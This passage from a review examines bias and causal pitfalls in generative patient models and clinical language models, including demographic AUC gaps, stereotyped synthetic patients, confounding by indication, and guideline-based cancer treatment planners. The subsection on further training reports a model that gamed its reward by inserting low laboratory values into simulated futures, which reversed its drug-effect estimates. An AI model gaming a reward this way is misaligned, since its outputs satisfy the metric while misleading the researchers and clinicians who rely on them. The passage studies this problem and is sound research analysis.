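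Users of a generative patient model face the same choice when they decide which simulated events to count. A hospital that ranks patients by their simulated visits or admissions is again using care as a proxy for need. Simulated diagnoses reflect need more closely, but they also depend on access to care.

### Gaps in models trained on health records

The most detailed comparison comes from Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, also known as the FoMoH benchmark. They trained six models on records from a New York medical centre with about 6.7 million patients, and separately on MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. They used each model's numerical summary of a patient to predict up to 14 outcomes and compared the AUC between demographic groups.

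These are some of the differences in AUC between the sexes in New York. CEHR-GPT is designed to generate synthetic records, while MOTOR learns to predict the time until events:

| Outcome | Best conventional model | CEHR-GPT | MOTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay of more than seven days | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.110 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
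| Osteoporosis | 0.105 | 0.137 | 0.102 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.077 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.382 | 0.113 | 0.067 |

For long hospital stays, the gap between the sexes ranged from 0.053 to 0.108 across all the models. A gap of 0.053 means that a model is about five percentage points less likely to rank a pair of patients correctly for one sex than for the other.

The average gap across all outcomes and groupings was 0.14 for the best conventional models and 0.05 to 0.09 for the six models trained on whole records. Jeanselme and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on large and diverse populations. However, CEHR-GPT's results for osteoporosis and schizophrenia show that a smaller average gap does not guarantee a smaller gap for every disease.

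Some of the gaps may be due to chance. Jeanselme and colleagues report absolute differences, which cannot be negative, so random error produces an expected gap of about 0.8 standard errors even when the true difference is zero. For chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a rare blood cancer, the Llama-based model had a racial gap of 0.160 with a standard error of 0.165, and the gap expected from chance alone is about 0.13. Race was also missing for 61.7% of the New York patients, and those with a recorded race may differ from the rest.

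The benchmark also compared patients by how often they used health care. For heart attacks, the gap between these groups was 0.261 for the best conventional model and 0.081 for MOTOR. Models trained on whole records may therefore perform better on sparse files, although the labels in those files may be incomplete.

*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of death in hospital and of intensive care stays longer than three days. It used 73,181 stays in MIMIC-IV and combined vital signs with chest X-rays and radiology reports. The AUC was similar for men and women but fell steadily with age. It was lower for Hispanic patients when predicting death, and for Asian patients when predicting length of stay.

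The decline with age may be partly due to the patients rather than the model, because people are harder to rank when nearly all are at high risk. Adding radiology reports raised the overall AUC for death from 0.878 to 0.894. Measures of demographic parity and equalised odds stayed stable as more data types were added, so the extra data neither added bias nor removed the existing gaps.

In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a model called HITGNN had an AUC of 0.50 for Asian patients, no better than guessing, though it had the best AUC of the tested models for the other racial groups and for both sexes. Asian patients make up only 2.7% of MIMIC-IV, which may explain some of the poor results for this group.

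All of these tests used models to predict a label, so they do not show whether whole simulated futures are equally good for each group. Pellegrini and colleagues came closer to testing this with EHR2Path, which simulates hospital stays hour by hour. They describe its performance as broadly stable across sexes and between common and rare conditions, with larger differences by age. However, its F1 score for predicting discharge diagnoses, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.43 for men and 0.51 for women. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so this difference is probably not due to chance, though men and women also have different diagnoses to predict.

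Waxler and colleagues state that they did not investigate Comet's performance or calibration within specific subpopulations, so their published results don't show whether its forecasts are equally reliable for Black and white patients, or for men and women. They had enough data to check, because they held back a tenth of 118 million patients for testing, and even a group that makes up 1% of the dataset should have more than 100,000 test patients. Leaving race out of a model would not remove the need for this check, since Delphi-2M reproduced ethnic differences without ethnicity as an input.

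### When a language model invents the patient

In a 2025 experiment, researchers asked seven open general language models to write patient records for 20 diseases without giving them any real records. The models were two versions of Meta's Llama 2, three of Alibaba's Qwen and two of 01.AI's Yi. Each model generated 100 records from each of ten prompts per disease, for a total of 140,000. The researchers then compared the patients' sex and race with US figures for each disease.

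The largest model in each family produced these shares of women:

| Disease | Real patients | Qwen-14B | Llama 2-13B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 74.1% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Major depression | 63.3% | 98.5% | 84.8% | 44.3% |
| High blood pressure | 47.8% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| COVID-19 | 45.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Colon cancer | 42.9% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

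Racial differences were less consistent. Every model generated too few Hispanic patients, by an average of 12 percentage points. About 15% of real patients with high blood pressure are Black, compared with 77% of those generated by Yi-34B and 1% of those generated by the smaller Yi-6B. Asian patients were underrepresented by less than one point on average, but only because large errors in both directions mostly cancelled out.

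The researchers concluded that larger models write more complete records but have stronger biases. The evidence that size increases bias is weak, because the trend for sex was not statistically significant and the smallest model often left out the patient's sex. Even in the records from Yi-6B, one of the smaller models, 81% of patients with high blood pressure were men.

Real disease rates explain the direction of some of these errors but not their size. Software that runs language models often sharpens their probabilities to favour the likeliest words. If a model gives one sex a probability p, sharpening with strength k changes it to

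pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With k = 3, a model that had learned the true share of women among people with rheumatoid arthritis would make 96% of these patients women, close to what the models did. But a model that had learned the true share of men among people with high blood pressure (52.2%) would make only 57% of these patients men. To reach 95% with k = 3, it would have to have learned a probability of about 73%.

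Such a skew probably arises because general language models learn mainly from web pages, books and articles, where patients are not a random sample. A textbook may illustrate a disease with its "typical" patient, journalists choose striking cases, and older medical studies often enrolled mostly men. A model can learn these patterns along with any clinical statistics in the text. The researchers suggest that social gender norms also contribute, but they could not trace the causes because the developers disclose little about their training data.

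Comet, by contrast, continues a history that starts with a real patient's sex and race, so it does not have to generate these from a stereotype, though it can still reproduce unequal care.

The seven language models are old, but some newer ones had a similar problem. Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT 4.5, ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write consultations for ten kinds of plastic surgery. All 40 patients were women aged 25 to 65, and ten were called Maria. Many of the operations, such as breast reconstruction, are mostly for women, so the lack of men is weak evidence of bias, but the operations explain the lack of older patients less well.

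Clinically trained reviewers nevertheless gave each model average scores of at least 4.5 out of 5 for realism. The researchers saw the lack of variety only when they looked at all 40 invented patients together, so judging records one at a time cannot detect this kind of bias.

### Can synthetic patients help small groups?

If a group has too few patients in the training data, developers can generate more. Supporters argue that this makes models more accurate for the group, while critics reply that a generator cannot add information that was missing from its training data.

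Several experiments support the view that generated data can reduce bias. Theodorou, Danek and colleagues (2025), in *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence*, used language models to create extra patients for underrepresented groups and rare outcomes. They report better predictions and less bias on multiple datasets. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, found a benefit for medical images, but results from images are weaker evidence about health records.

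*Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* reports that synthetic cohorts with a chosen mix of patients led to fairer prediction models. It also describes a case where extra patients might help. A model that predicted a type of fluid treatment did well overall but scored below 0.5 for patients with government insurance. This is worse than random guessing, so reversing the model's ranking of these patients would have worked better. The real data may therefore have contained a useful pattern for this group that the model did not learn because it fitted the majority's pattern instead, although a small group can also score below 0.5 by chance.

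Added records can correct such neglect even if they contain no new information. Suppose a model uses one cut-off for a blood test, and the best value is 10 for Group A and 14 for Group B. Minimising the squared error over 950 patients from Group A and 50 from Group B gives a cut-off of 10.2. Adding 900 synthetic patients to Group B raises it to 12. This is 2 units too low for Group B instead of 3.8, but 2 units too high for Group A instead of 0.2.

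Including each of the 50 real patients 19 times would have had the same effect. To show that a generator adds something, an experiment therefore has to compare it with simpler ways of giving a small group more weight. The 2024 review *Large language models and synthetic health data* calls for comparisons with other fairness methods. *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness* (2025) includes a comparison with SMOTE, an older technique that creates records by blending similar real ones. The paper reports high-quality synthetic data but describes the work as addressing only part of the problem of unequal representation.

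Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, warns that adding synthetic patients may make a dataset look fair while misrepresenting the people it is supposed to include. In Baggio's example, people from deprived areas are 15% of the population but only 0.5% of a dataset. A generator can fill the gap with artificial people, but it has to infer their illnesses from the few real people in that group and from patients in other groups. Filling the gap this way may also reduce the pressure to recruit real people from deprived areas.

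Adding synthetic patients to a small group can make a wrong estimate look precise. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 people includes 50 (0.5%) from deprived areas. In deprived areas generally, 10% of people have a certain disease, but by chance only three of the 50 do (6%). A sample of this size will contain three cases or fewer about a quarter of the time. Raising the group's share of the dataset to 15% takes 1,706 synthetic people. If 6% of them also have the disease, a researcher who treats them as real will calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 7%, which excludes the true rate. The 50 real people alone would have given a much wider interval that includes it.

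Experiments also support the concern that generators change the differences between groups. In *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*, Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022) trained prediction models on real records and on synthetic versions made by the generator HealthGAN. The two sets of models had different fairness scores, and techniques for reducing bias worked differently on them. The 2024 review cites another finding by Bhanot and colleagues that synthetic sleep data were more realistic for some age groups than for others.

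Baggio's strongest claim, that generators cannot realistically portray patients who are absent from their data, has less direct support. The main evidence comes from weather forecasting, where a model trained only on weaker tropical cyclones could not predict strong ones. Baggio acknowledges that researchers have not adequately studied this limit in health care. Baggio also argues that it is extremely hard to tell whether these systems amplify bias because they are opaque. This seems too pessimistic, because researchers can compare generated and real patients group by group without knowing how the generator works, provided they have enough real patients from each group.

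The two sides are partly describing different situations. When a dataset contains a few hundred patients from a group but a model gives them too little weight, adding generated records can improve its predictions. When the dataset has almost nobody from the group, or only those who reached a specialist hospital, generated records will mostly repeat the existing ones or copy patterns from other groups. Copying works if the disease behaves the same way in both groups, but checking this requires real patients. A fairness constraint in the generator does not avoid the problem, because it can equalise a chosen measure without revealing the true rate.

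Language models complicate the critics' argument because they can add knowledge from outside the dataset. A model trained on text about a rare disease may describe it better than five patient files could. But its training text may also lead it to portray almost everyone with high blood pressure as a man. A fair test would be to train one prediction model with the synthetic patients and another with the small group's real patients given more weight, then compare both on real patients from that group whose records were not used to train either model or the generator.

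## What goes wrong when past treatment is read as treatment advice?

A model trained on health records can make a helpful drug look harmful, because doctors give many drugs mainly to their sickest patients. It can also suggest a treatment only because doctors used to prescribe it. Linking a model to treatment guidelines corrects some outdated habits, but guidelines often allow several treatments and rest on weak evidence for some patients.

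### Three questions about a treatment

1. What did doctors usually do for patients like this one?
2. What happened to the patients who received that treatment?
3. What would happen to this patient with the treatment, and what without it?

A generative patient model learns to answer the first two questions because the answers are frequencies in its training data, but treatment advice depends on the third. Statisticians write the second question as P(outcome | history, treatment) and the third as P(outcome | history, do(treatment)). The "do" means that someone assigns the treatment regardless of the patient's condition, for example by coin toss in a randomised trial.

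The two probabilities agree only under certain conditions, and *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) names two. The history must contain whatever led the doctor to order the treatment, and similar patients must have received each option.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Confounding by indication is a false impression of a drug's effect that arises because sicker patients are more likely to receive it. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a severe form of a disease and 100 with a mild form, and doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones:

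| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 24 of 80 die (30%) | 8 of 20 die (40%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 6.4 of 80 die on average (8%) |
| All patients | 25 of 100 die (25%) | 14.4 of 100 die (14.4%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death both in patients with the severe form and in those without it, but treated patients die more often overall because 80% of them have the severe form, compared with 20% of untreated patients.

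If the records do not include severity, a perfectly fitted model will predict a 25% risk of death after the drug and 14.4% without it. Both forecasts are well calibrated, but measuring the drug's effect requires comparing the same mix of patients with and without it. If all 200 patients received the drug, 17.5% would die (the average of 30% and 5%), and if none did, 24% would die. The drug therefore prevents 6.5 deaths per 100 patients, although comparing the model's two forecasts would suggest that it causes 10.6.

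Errors in recorded severity may still make a helpful drug look harmful. Suppose the chart gives the right severity for 80% of both treated and untreated patients. Among patients labelled severe, 28.5% of the treated and 24.0% of the untreated die, so the drug still looks harmful. If the labels are right for 95% of patients, the drug looks helpful for those labelled severe (29.7% of the treated die, against 34.4% of the untreated) but still slightly harmful for those labelled mild (9.3% against 8.4%). More patients or a larger network would not change these figures, because they are the true frequencies in the records.

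### Copying doctors, or copying their results

A model can turn records into advice by suggesting what doctors usually did, or by suggesting the option that had better results. In the example above, with severity missing from the records, these rules would have the following effects:

| Rule | Who gets the drug | Deaths among 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 80% of severe and 20% of mild patients | 39.4 |
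| A model that copies how often doctors treat | A random half | 41.5 |
| A model that picks the option with fewer recorded deaths | Nobody | 48 |
| The best rule | Everybody | 35 |

The copying model does worse than the doctors because it has no information on which patients are severely ill. The model that relies on recorded results does worst. Its forecasts are accurate for the patients doctors chose to treat, but they no longer apply when the model is used to choose whom to treat.

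*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) considers a language model that learns to write treatment plans from doctors' notes, and argues that better records would let it match the doctors but not surpass them. If the doctors' usual care is not the best available, or follows a guideline that is not ideal, a faithful imitation of it will have the same flaw. In the example, doctors leave 80% of mild patients untreated, although the drug would cut their risk from 8% to 5%.

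### Why simulated remdesivir use fell

Some "what-if" simulations test how well a model has learned doctors' habits. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the records of 340,659 patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital up to December 2022. They took patients admitted with COVID-19 in 2023, changed one fact in each history, and simulated the next seven days 256 times.

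In 183 admissions, researchers raised the patient's creatinine by 1, 3 or 5 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Simulated use of the antiviral drug remdesivir fell, and simulated deaths rose. When the researchers instead raised a marker of inflammation, both simulated remdesivir use and simulated deaths rose. Adding 5 to 15 years to the patient's age had no consistent effect on simulated remdesivir use.

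The fall in remdesivir use is a change in how doctors prescribe. Treatment guidelines at the time advised caution with the drug in patients with poor kidney function, and Akagi and colleagues based their expected result on that advice. The model had evidently learned this prescribing pattern and applied it to a new year's patients. But if later research showed the drug to be safe for patients with poor kidney function, a model trained on records up to 2022 would still predict lower use in this group.

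The experiment does not show whether remdesivir helps or harms patients with poor kidney function, because the rise in deaths combines the risk from kidney disease with any effect of receiving less remdesivir. To estimate the drug's effect, the researchers would have had to compare deaths between patient histories that were identical except for the drug, then check the difference against a trial. They did not simulate treatment choices, which they say require causal modelling.

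The paper suggests that simulations showing higher mortality at older ages could encourage patients to start treatment sooner. This does not follow from the experiment, which raised the simulated patients' ages but did not compare early with late treatment.

### FlatASCEND's ten drug tests

*FlatASCEND* reports a more direct test, in which the researchers added drugs to real patients' histories and compared the simulated results with known drug effects. The main test used MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, and an "incident-user" design, which starts when a patient first receives a drug:

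1. Cut the patient's history just before the first dose.
2. Make two copies, and add the drug to one and a comparison treatment to the other.
3. Generate 200 futures from each copy, blocking further drugs of the same class.
4. Average the outcome over each set of futures and take the difference, which gives one number per patient.
5. Test whether these numbers tend to fall on one side of zero across about 500 patients.

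Counting each patient once prevents false precision. When the researchers counted every simulated future as a separate observation, warfarin's effect on blood clotting in 200 patients looked highly significant (p < 0.0001). When they counted each patient once, the same comparison gave p = 0.72, so 200 patients were too few to detect the effect.

The design doesn't remove confounding by indication. It subtracts the patient's earlier test results from both averages, but both copies have the same history, so the subtraction cancels out when the averages are compared. The remaining difference is the one the model has learned to predict between the drugs, including any part that comes from how doctors choose which patients get each drug.

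The table gives the ten results. Laboratory values are on a five-step scale, so +0.1 means an average rise of a tenth of a step.

| Drug and outcome | Simulated effect | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, clotting time (INR) | +0.052 | Correct |
| Steroids, blood sugar | +0.119 | Correct |
| Furosemide compared with spironolactone, potassium | −0.061 | Correct |
| Diuretics, potassium | −0.040 | Correct |
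| Vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), death | +6.9 points | Correct as a prescribing pattern |
| Statins in sepsis, death | −0.4 points | Correct as a prescribing pattern |
| Insulin, blood sugar | +0.104 | Wrong |
| Anticoagulants as a class, clotting time | −0.011 | Wrong |
| Steroids in sepsis, death | +1.4 points | Wrong |
| Statins, blood sugar | +0.012 | Wrong, no effect expected |

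The paper counts six directions as correct, but only four of these are known effects of a drug on the body. It counts the vasopressor result as correct because patients who receive these drugs do die more often. That association reflects confounding by indication, and reading it as treatment advice would be a serious error.

The paper's verdicts on statins are inconsistent. A trial found that statins do not reduce deaths in sepsis, and the paper accepts a small but statistically significant reduction in deaths as compatible with that finding. Yet it rejects a small, statistically significant effect on blood sugar because no effect was expected.

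Nine of the ten effects were statistically significant, including three of the four wrong ones. Significance here shows only that the model responds consistently to a drug.

The paper gives a different explanation for each failure. Doctors prescribe insulin because blood sugar is high, so the model learned to predict high readings after insulin. Doctors also give steroids to the sicker patients with sepsis. Anticoagulants work in several ways, so an average over the whole class hides warfarin's effect. For statins and blood sugar, the paper suggests that remaining differences in patients' metabolic health may explain the result. It concludes that the model learned the associations in its data without separating correlation from causation.

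The researchers also shuffled the order of events in 200 patients' histories before adding the drug. The effects of steroids on blood sugar and of diuretics on potassium fell by about half, while the false effect of insulin barely changed. This suggests that the correct results are not just luck and that they depend more on the individual patient's history than the false one does. But with only three drug effects tested, shuffling cannot yet be used to tell true effects from false ones.

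### When further training made the drug effects worse

The researchers also tried to improve the drug effects with preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour outputs that score better on a chosen measure. Here, the score was based on simulated laboratory values. They used a separate, private dataset of about 61,000 people with diabetes, so the result does not apply to the ten tests above.

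The model got the direction right in all three drug comparisons before this training, but the best version afterwards got none right. For GLP-1 drugs compared with sulphonylureas, two kinds of diabetes medicine, the odds ratio went from 0.98 (the right direction) to 2.03 (the wrong direction). The model had learned to insert low laboratory values into the futures it generated for treated patients, which raised its score without making those futures more realistic.

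The associations the model lost were weak, with an odds ratio of 0.98 indicating almost no effect. But the final error was large, and its cause could affect other projects. Laboratory values were both the reward and the test of success, so the model could improve them directly without learning how drugs work. The paper suggests rewarding one kind of outcome, such as laboratory values, and testing on another, such as heart attacks.

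### Good forecasts, wrong treatment effects

TWICE shows that a model can forecast well and still get treatment effects wrong. Lyu, Li and colleagues trained it on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. On 19 forecasting tasks its average AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 purpose-built models.

They then added orders to patients' records and compared the simulated futures with futures in which the drugs under test were forbidden. They chose the expected results in advance, and included opposite treatments and an inert drug as controls. These are some of the changes in probability, in percentage points:

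| Situation | Order added | Outcome | Change | As expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | Insulin, which lowers potassium | Next potassium test below 5.5 | +1.8 | Yes |
| High potassium | Potassium chloride, which raises it | Next potassium test below 5.5 | +1.3 | No |
| Low blood pressure | Norepinephrine, which raises pressure | Next pressure reading at least 65 | −1.4 | No |
| High potassium | Insulin | Low blood sugar within 6 hours | +3.1 | Yes, a side effect |
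| Start of ventilation | Dexmedetomidine, a sedative | Very slow heartbeat within 6 hours | +3.3 | Yes, a side effect |

In all four situations where the researchers compared a right treatment with an opposite one, the model did not predict that the opposite treatment would make the problem worse. For potassium chloride, one possible explanation is that doctors give it despite a high potassium reading when they suspect a faulty blood sample. The next sample is then often normal, and the model may have learned to expect this.

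The model got the direction of all four tested side effects right. Doctors rarely prescribe a drug for its side effects, so these are less closely tied to the reason for the order. Pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should not affect any of these outcomes, changed them by at most 0.6 points, so the model had not simply learned to treat every order as a sign of illness. It seems to have learned some real drug effects, but least reliably those that matter most when choosing a treatment.

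The problem probably comes more from the records than from this type of network. A conventional decision-tree model trained on the same situations made a much larger error with norepinephrine, lowering its predicted chance of adequate blood pressure by 14.7 points. Lyu, Li and colleagues suggest adding notes and images, which contain some of the doctor's reasoning, but they expect that any model trained only on observational records may still be confounded.

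Comparisons with trials were also discouraging. In the RECOVERY trial, the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients, with a rate ratio of 0.64. TWICE's simulation of the trial gave a risk ratio of 0.95, with a confidence interval that included no effect. The model matched a second trial, in which a muscle-relaxing drug made no difference to deaths. But no single order in either simulation changed the predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 points, so TWICE would have matched almost any trial that found no effect.

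### Can trials or simulations settle the question?

The model that agrees best with trials was trained mainly on research data rather than records of routine care. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) trained HealthFormer on data from more than 15,000 participants in a research cohort, who had detailed measurements at planned visits. They compared its simulated effects with 41 results from randomised trials. The simulated effect was in the same direction as the trial result in all 41 cases, and its size fell within the trial's confidence interval in 30.

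This is much better than FlatASCEND's record, perhaps partly because planned measurements do not depend on a doctor suspecting that something is wrong. The tasks also differ. HealthFormer mostly deals with gradual changes in measurements such as cholesterol, while TWICE deals with emergencies in which doctors react to a patient's condition within minutes.

HealthFormer also predicted individual results in a six-month nutrition trial. The average correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.64 when the model used data collected during the trial and 0.39 when it used only starting measurements. Only the 0.39 figure is relevant to a choice made before treatment begins.

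Researchers can also test models on artificial patients, each of whom can be observed both with and without treatment. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes such a test using Synthea, a program that generates fictional patients. The researchers ran the same population with and without blood pressure drugs and found a true average effect of −20.48 mmHg in 19,618 pairs. In one version, each patient appears in only one group, chosen by a formula based on the patient's identification number. This assignment is effectively random, so success would show that a model can learn a drug effect, but not that it can overcome confounding by indication.

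*EHR-MPC* (Pickard, Qi and Li, 2026) describes a planner for sepsis care that simulates the results of possible treatments and picks the one with the best simulated result. On patients from eight hospitals, the planner performed about as well as earlier methods when tested on recorded care, and better in simulation. The simulation result is weak evidence if the simulator has learned false drug effects, because a planner will tend to choose treatments whose benefits the simulator exaggerates.

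Tests on recorded care can also be confounded. They give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the planner would have done. In the example of the 200 patients, with severity unrecorded, such a test would estimate a death rate of 14.4% for never treating, when the true rate is 24%, and 25% for treating everyone, when the true rate is 17.5%. It would therefore rank never treating, the worst rule, above treating everyone.

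One safeguard is to let the system decline to answer. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) describes a procedure in which researchers first consult clinicians and use partly simulated data to check whether the question can be answered. The finished system then either recommends a treatment or defers. Deferring helps when few similar patients received one of the options, because that shortage is visible in the data. It helps less when relevant information was never recorded.

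### GatorOnco: plans that follow current guidelines

Another approach is to base recommendations on guidelines, which draw on trials and expert judgement. *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes GatorOnco, a language model that searches the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres, while it writes a treatment plan.

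GatorOnco is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers trained further on 282 billion tokens of text, mostly from clinical notes at the University of Florida. Oncologists there then prepared 395 patient cases, 316 for development and 79 for testing. The cases went back to 2012, so the oncologists updated old treatment plans to current standards before using them for training, which removed some outdated care from the training data.

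GatorOnco named exactly the same set of possible treatment types as the experts in 73 of the 79 test cases. Five oncologists also rated written plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them:

| | GatorOnco | Oncologists' plans | Original Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.09 | 4.11 | Significantly lower |
| Agreement with current guidelines | 4.04 | 3.98 | Significantly lower |
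| Safety | 4.22 | 4.22 | 2.72 |
| Readability | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.22 |
| Completeness | 3.91 | 3.52 | 3.77 |

These are strong results for a small model, and blind rating is a good design. But all five raters worked at the university that supplied the cases, and two had helped prepare them. If doctors there share a preference for one treatment, plans that recommend it would be rated higher. The completeness score may be higher partly because doctors write notes for colleagues who already know the patient. Above all, the study did not measure what happened to patients. It shows that GatorOnco writes plans that these oncologists approve of. Its developers describe it as a prototype not ready for use in care.

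### CancerGUIDE: following the guideline step by step

*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find the right path through the NCCN guideline for non-small cell lung cancer. Thirteen doctors traced 121 real patients through the guideline's decision tree, taking an average of 46.5 minutes per case. The best models, GPT-5 and o3, reached the same final treatment as the doctors in 36.4% of cases.

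Two doctors traced the same patient in only 11 cases, and they agreed on the treatment in 63.6% of these. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%, so it is unclear whether the models are far behind the doctors or only slightly behind.

Unell and colleagues argue against using the treatment a patient received as the correct answer, because treatment also depends on the patient's wishes, drug supply and local rules. However, they instructed the doctors to trace the care the patient had received and to mark it if it broke the guideline, so past care still shaped the reference answers. Models often failed to recognise care that broke the guideline, a serious weakness in a tool meant to correct past practice.

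The researchers trained a second model to predict which answers were right, mainly from how often repeated runs and different models gave the same answer. Its predictions, which had an AUC of 0.804, could help a doctor decide when to check an answer, but models that share a systematic error will give the same wrong answer.

Newer models had similar difficulties on a larger test. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 on 1,586 questions based on NCCN guidelines. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 37.2% correctly. For 35.7% of the questions, no model gave a correct answer. The scoring was strict, but oncologists who checked a sample mostly agreed with it.

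In a separate set of 419 questions, models had to name the treatment that doctors had given in published cases of colorectal cancer. The best score was 33.8%, from a different model, GLM-5.1. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so an answer marked wrong may still be good advice. Zhang and colleagues therefore report these results separately from those on the questions about what guidelines recommend.

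### What guidelines remove, and what they leave

A current guideline can correct care that was already outdated or contrary to the evidence, which was true of a large share of past care. Lyu, Peng and colleagues cite a finding that about 25% of colorectal cancer patients received a first treatment that did not follow guidelines. The NCCN made 241 updates to its guidelines in 2024, so a model that imitates ten years of records will often be out of date. However, some departures from guidelines had good reasons, such as a patient's refusal of surgery, and a system that always follows the guideline would not allow for them.

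Guidelines can also reduce unequal treatment. If doctors offered chemotherapy less often to poor patients than to rich patients with the same cancer, a system that applied guidelines using only the medical facts would recommend it equally to both groups. But this works only if those facts are in the record. If poor patients are less likely to get the genetic test that a drug requires, the system will recommend the drug to them less often, or ask for a test that they may struggle to get.

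Local habits survive wherever a guideline allows a choice. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, 920 of the 1,586 guideline questions involved choosing between permitted options. For example, the NCCN allows two drug combinations, FOLFOX and CAPOX, after surgery for stage III colon cancer. GatorOnco's training gives no reward if the type of treatment differs from the experts' choice. If the type matches, the reward is

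1 + 0.5 × (2 × shared drugs ÷ total drugs in both plans)

FOLFOX contains three drugs and CAPOX contains two, one of which is also in FOLFOX. If the expert chose FOLFOX, the model receives a reward of 1.5 for recommending FOLFOX and 1.2 for CAPOX. Sometimes the expert had a medical reason for the choice, but if the expert was only following the hospital's custom, the model learns to follow it too.

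Guidelines are also limited by the trials behind them, which often enrol few patients who are very old, frail or ill with several diseases. Suppose a trial of 1,000 patients includes only 50 over the age of 80, split equally between the drug and usual care, and that the drug cuts deaths from 40% to 30% at every age. The margin of error on this 10-point difference is about 6 points for the younger patients but about 26 points for those over 80, so the trial cannot show whether the drug helps or harms the older group. The guideline may still recommend the drug for all adults, and a system that repeats the recommendation will word it as confidently for a patient of 85 as for one of 45.

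Health records contain many more patients over 80 than trials do, but using the records to fill this gap brings back confounding, sometimes in the opposite direction. Doctors tend to give harsh treatments such as chemotherapy to the fittest of their older patients, who would have lived longer anyway. This makes the treatment look better than it is, and a model trained on these records could recommend it to frail patients whom it would harm.

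## What do these problems look like in cancer data?

Some of the largest cancer datasets include only patients whose tumours were genetically tested. In the United States, doctors order these tests less often for Black patients and people with public insurance, so models trained on the datasets learn from fewer of these patients. The Genie Digital Twin, which was trained on one such dataset, ranks cancer patients by risk better than the other methods its developers tried. The developers name hallucination and inherited bias as risks, but they published no test of either.

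### Turning clinic records into a cancer dataset

A diagnosis code shows that a patient has lung cancer, but not whether the tumour grew last month. Cancer researchers therefore combine several kinds of information:

| Information | Where it comes from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, drugs, blood tests | Coded entries in the clinic's records | Care at other clinics is missing |
| Progression (growth or spread of the cancer) and its date | Doctors' notes and scan reports | The reader picks the wrong date |
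| Line of treatment (the drugs a patient takes until the doctor changes them) | Drug names and dates | A swap between similar drugs looks like a new line |
| Mutations in the tumour | A laboratory's genetic test | Untested patients have no entry |

Flatiron Health, an American company, collects records from about 280 cancer clinics. Its advanced lung cancer dataset includes only patients with a lung cancer code at visits on two different days since 2011, a matching pathology report and evidence of advanced disease (Brnabic, Lipkovich and colleagues, 2025, *Next-Generation Sequencing–Based Testing Among Patients*).

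For over a decade, Flatiron relied on trained people to find progression in the notes. Earlier software struggled to pick out the right date among the many in a chart, according to Clinical Research News' *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (2025). A wrong date can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a scan shows growth on 1 March and the doctor changes the drug on 10 March. If the reader dates the growth from a 20 March note, the new drug seems to have failed within ten days.

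Language models now do some of this reading. ASCO AI in Oncology's *From Task-Specific Tools to Generalist Models* (2026) describes a study of 10,327 lung cancer patients in which a language model's error rate was 7%, compared with 14.2% for people. Human readers are therefore an imperfect standard for judging a model.

Flatiron adds genetic data to its records by linking them to tests by Foundation Medicine, a company that sequences tumours. Every patient in the linked database has had at least one of these tests, which cover more than 300 genes, according to *Penalized regression for left‐truncated and right‐censored survival data*.

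### Patients without a genetic test

Brnabic and colleagues examined 31,407 patients in Flatiron's lung cancer data, and 57% of them had no record of next-generation sequencing, which reads many genes at once. Their counts give these testing rates:

| Group | Share with sequencing |
|---|---|
| Asian patients | 53% |
| White patients | 43% |
| Black patients | 38% |
| Private insurance only | 51% |
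| Public insurance only | 39% |
| Diagnosed in 2011 | 8% |
| Diagnosed in 2016 | 40% |
| Diagnosed in 2021 | 81% |

Many patients without sequencing had older single-gene tests, and only 20% of all patients had neither kind of test. However, the study included only people who received drug treatment and had at least three months of follow-up, so it left out those who died soon after diagnosis, who had little time to get a test.

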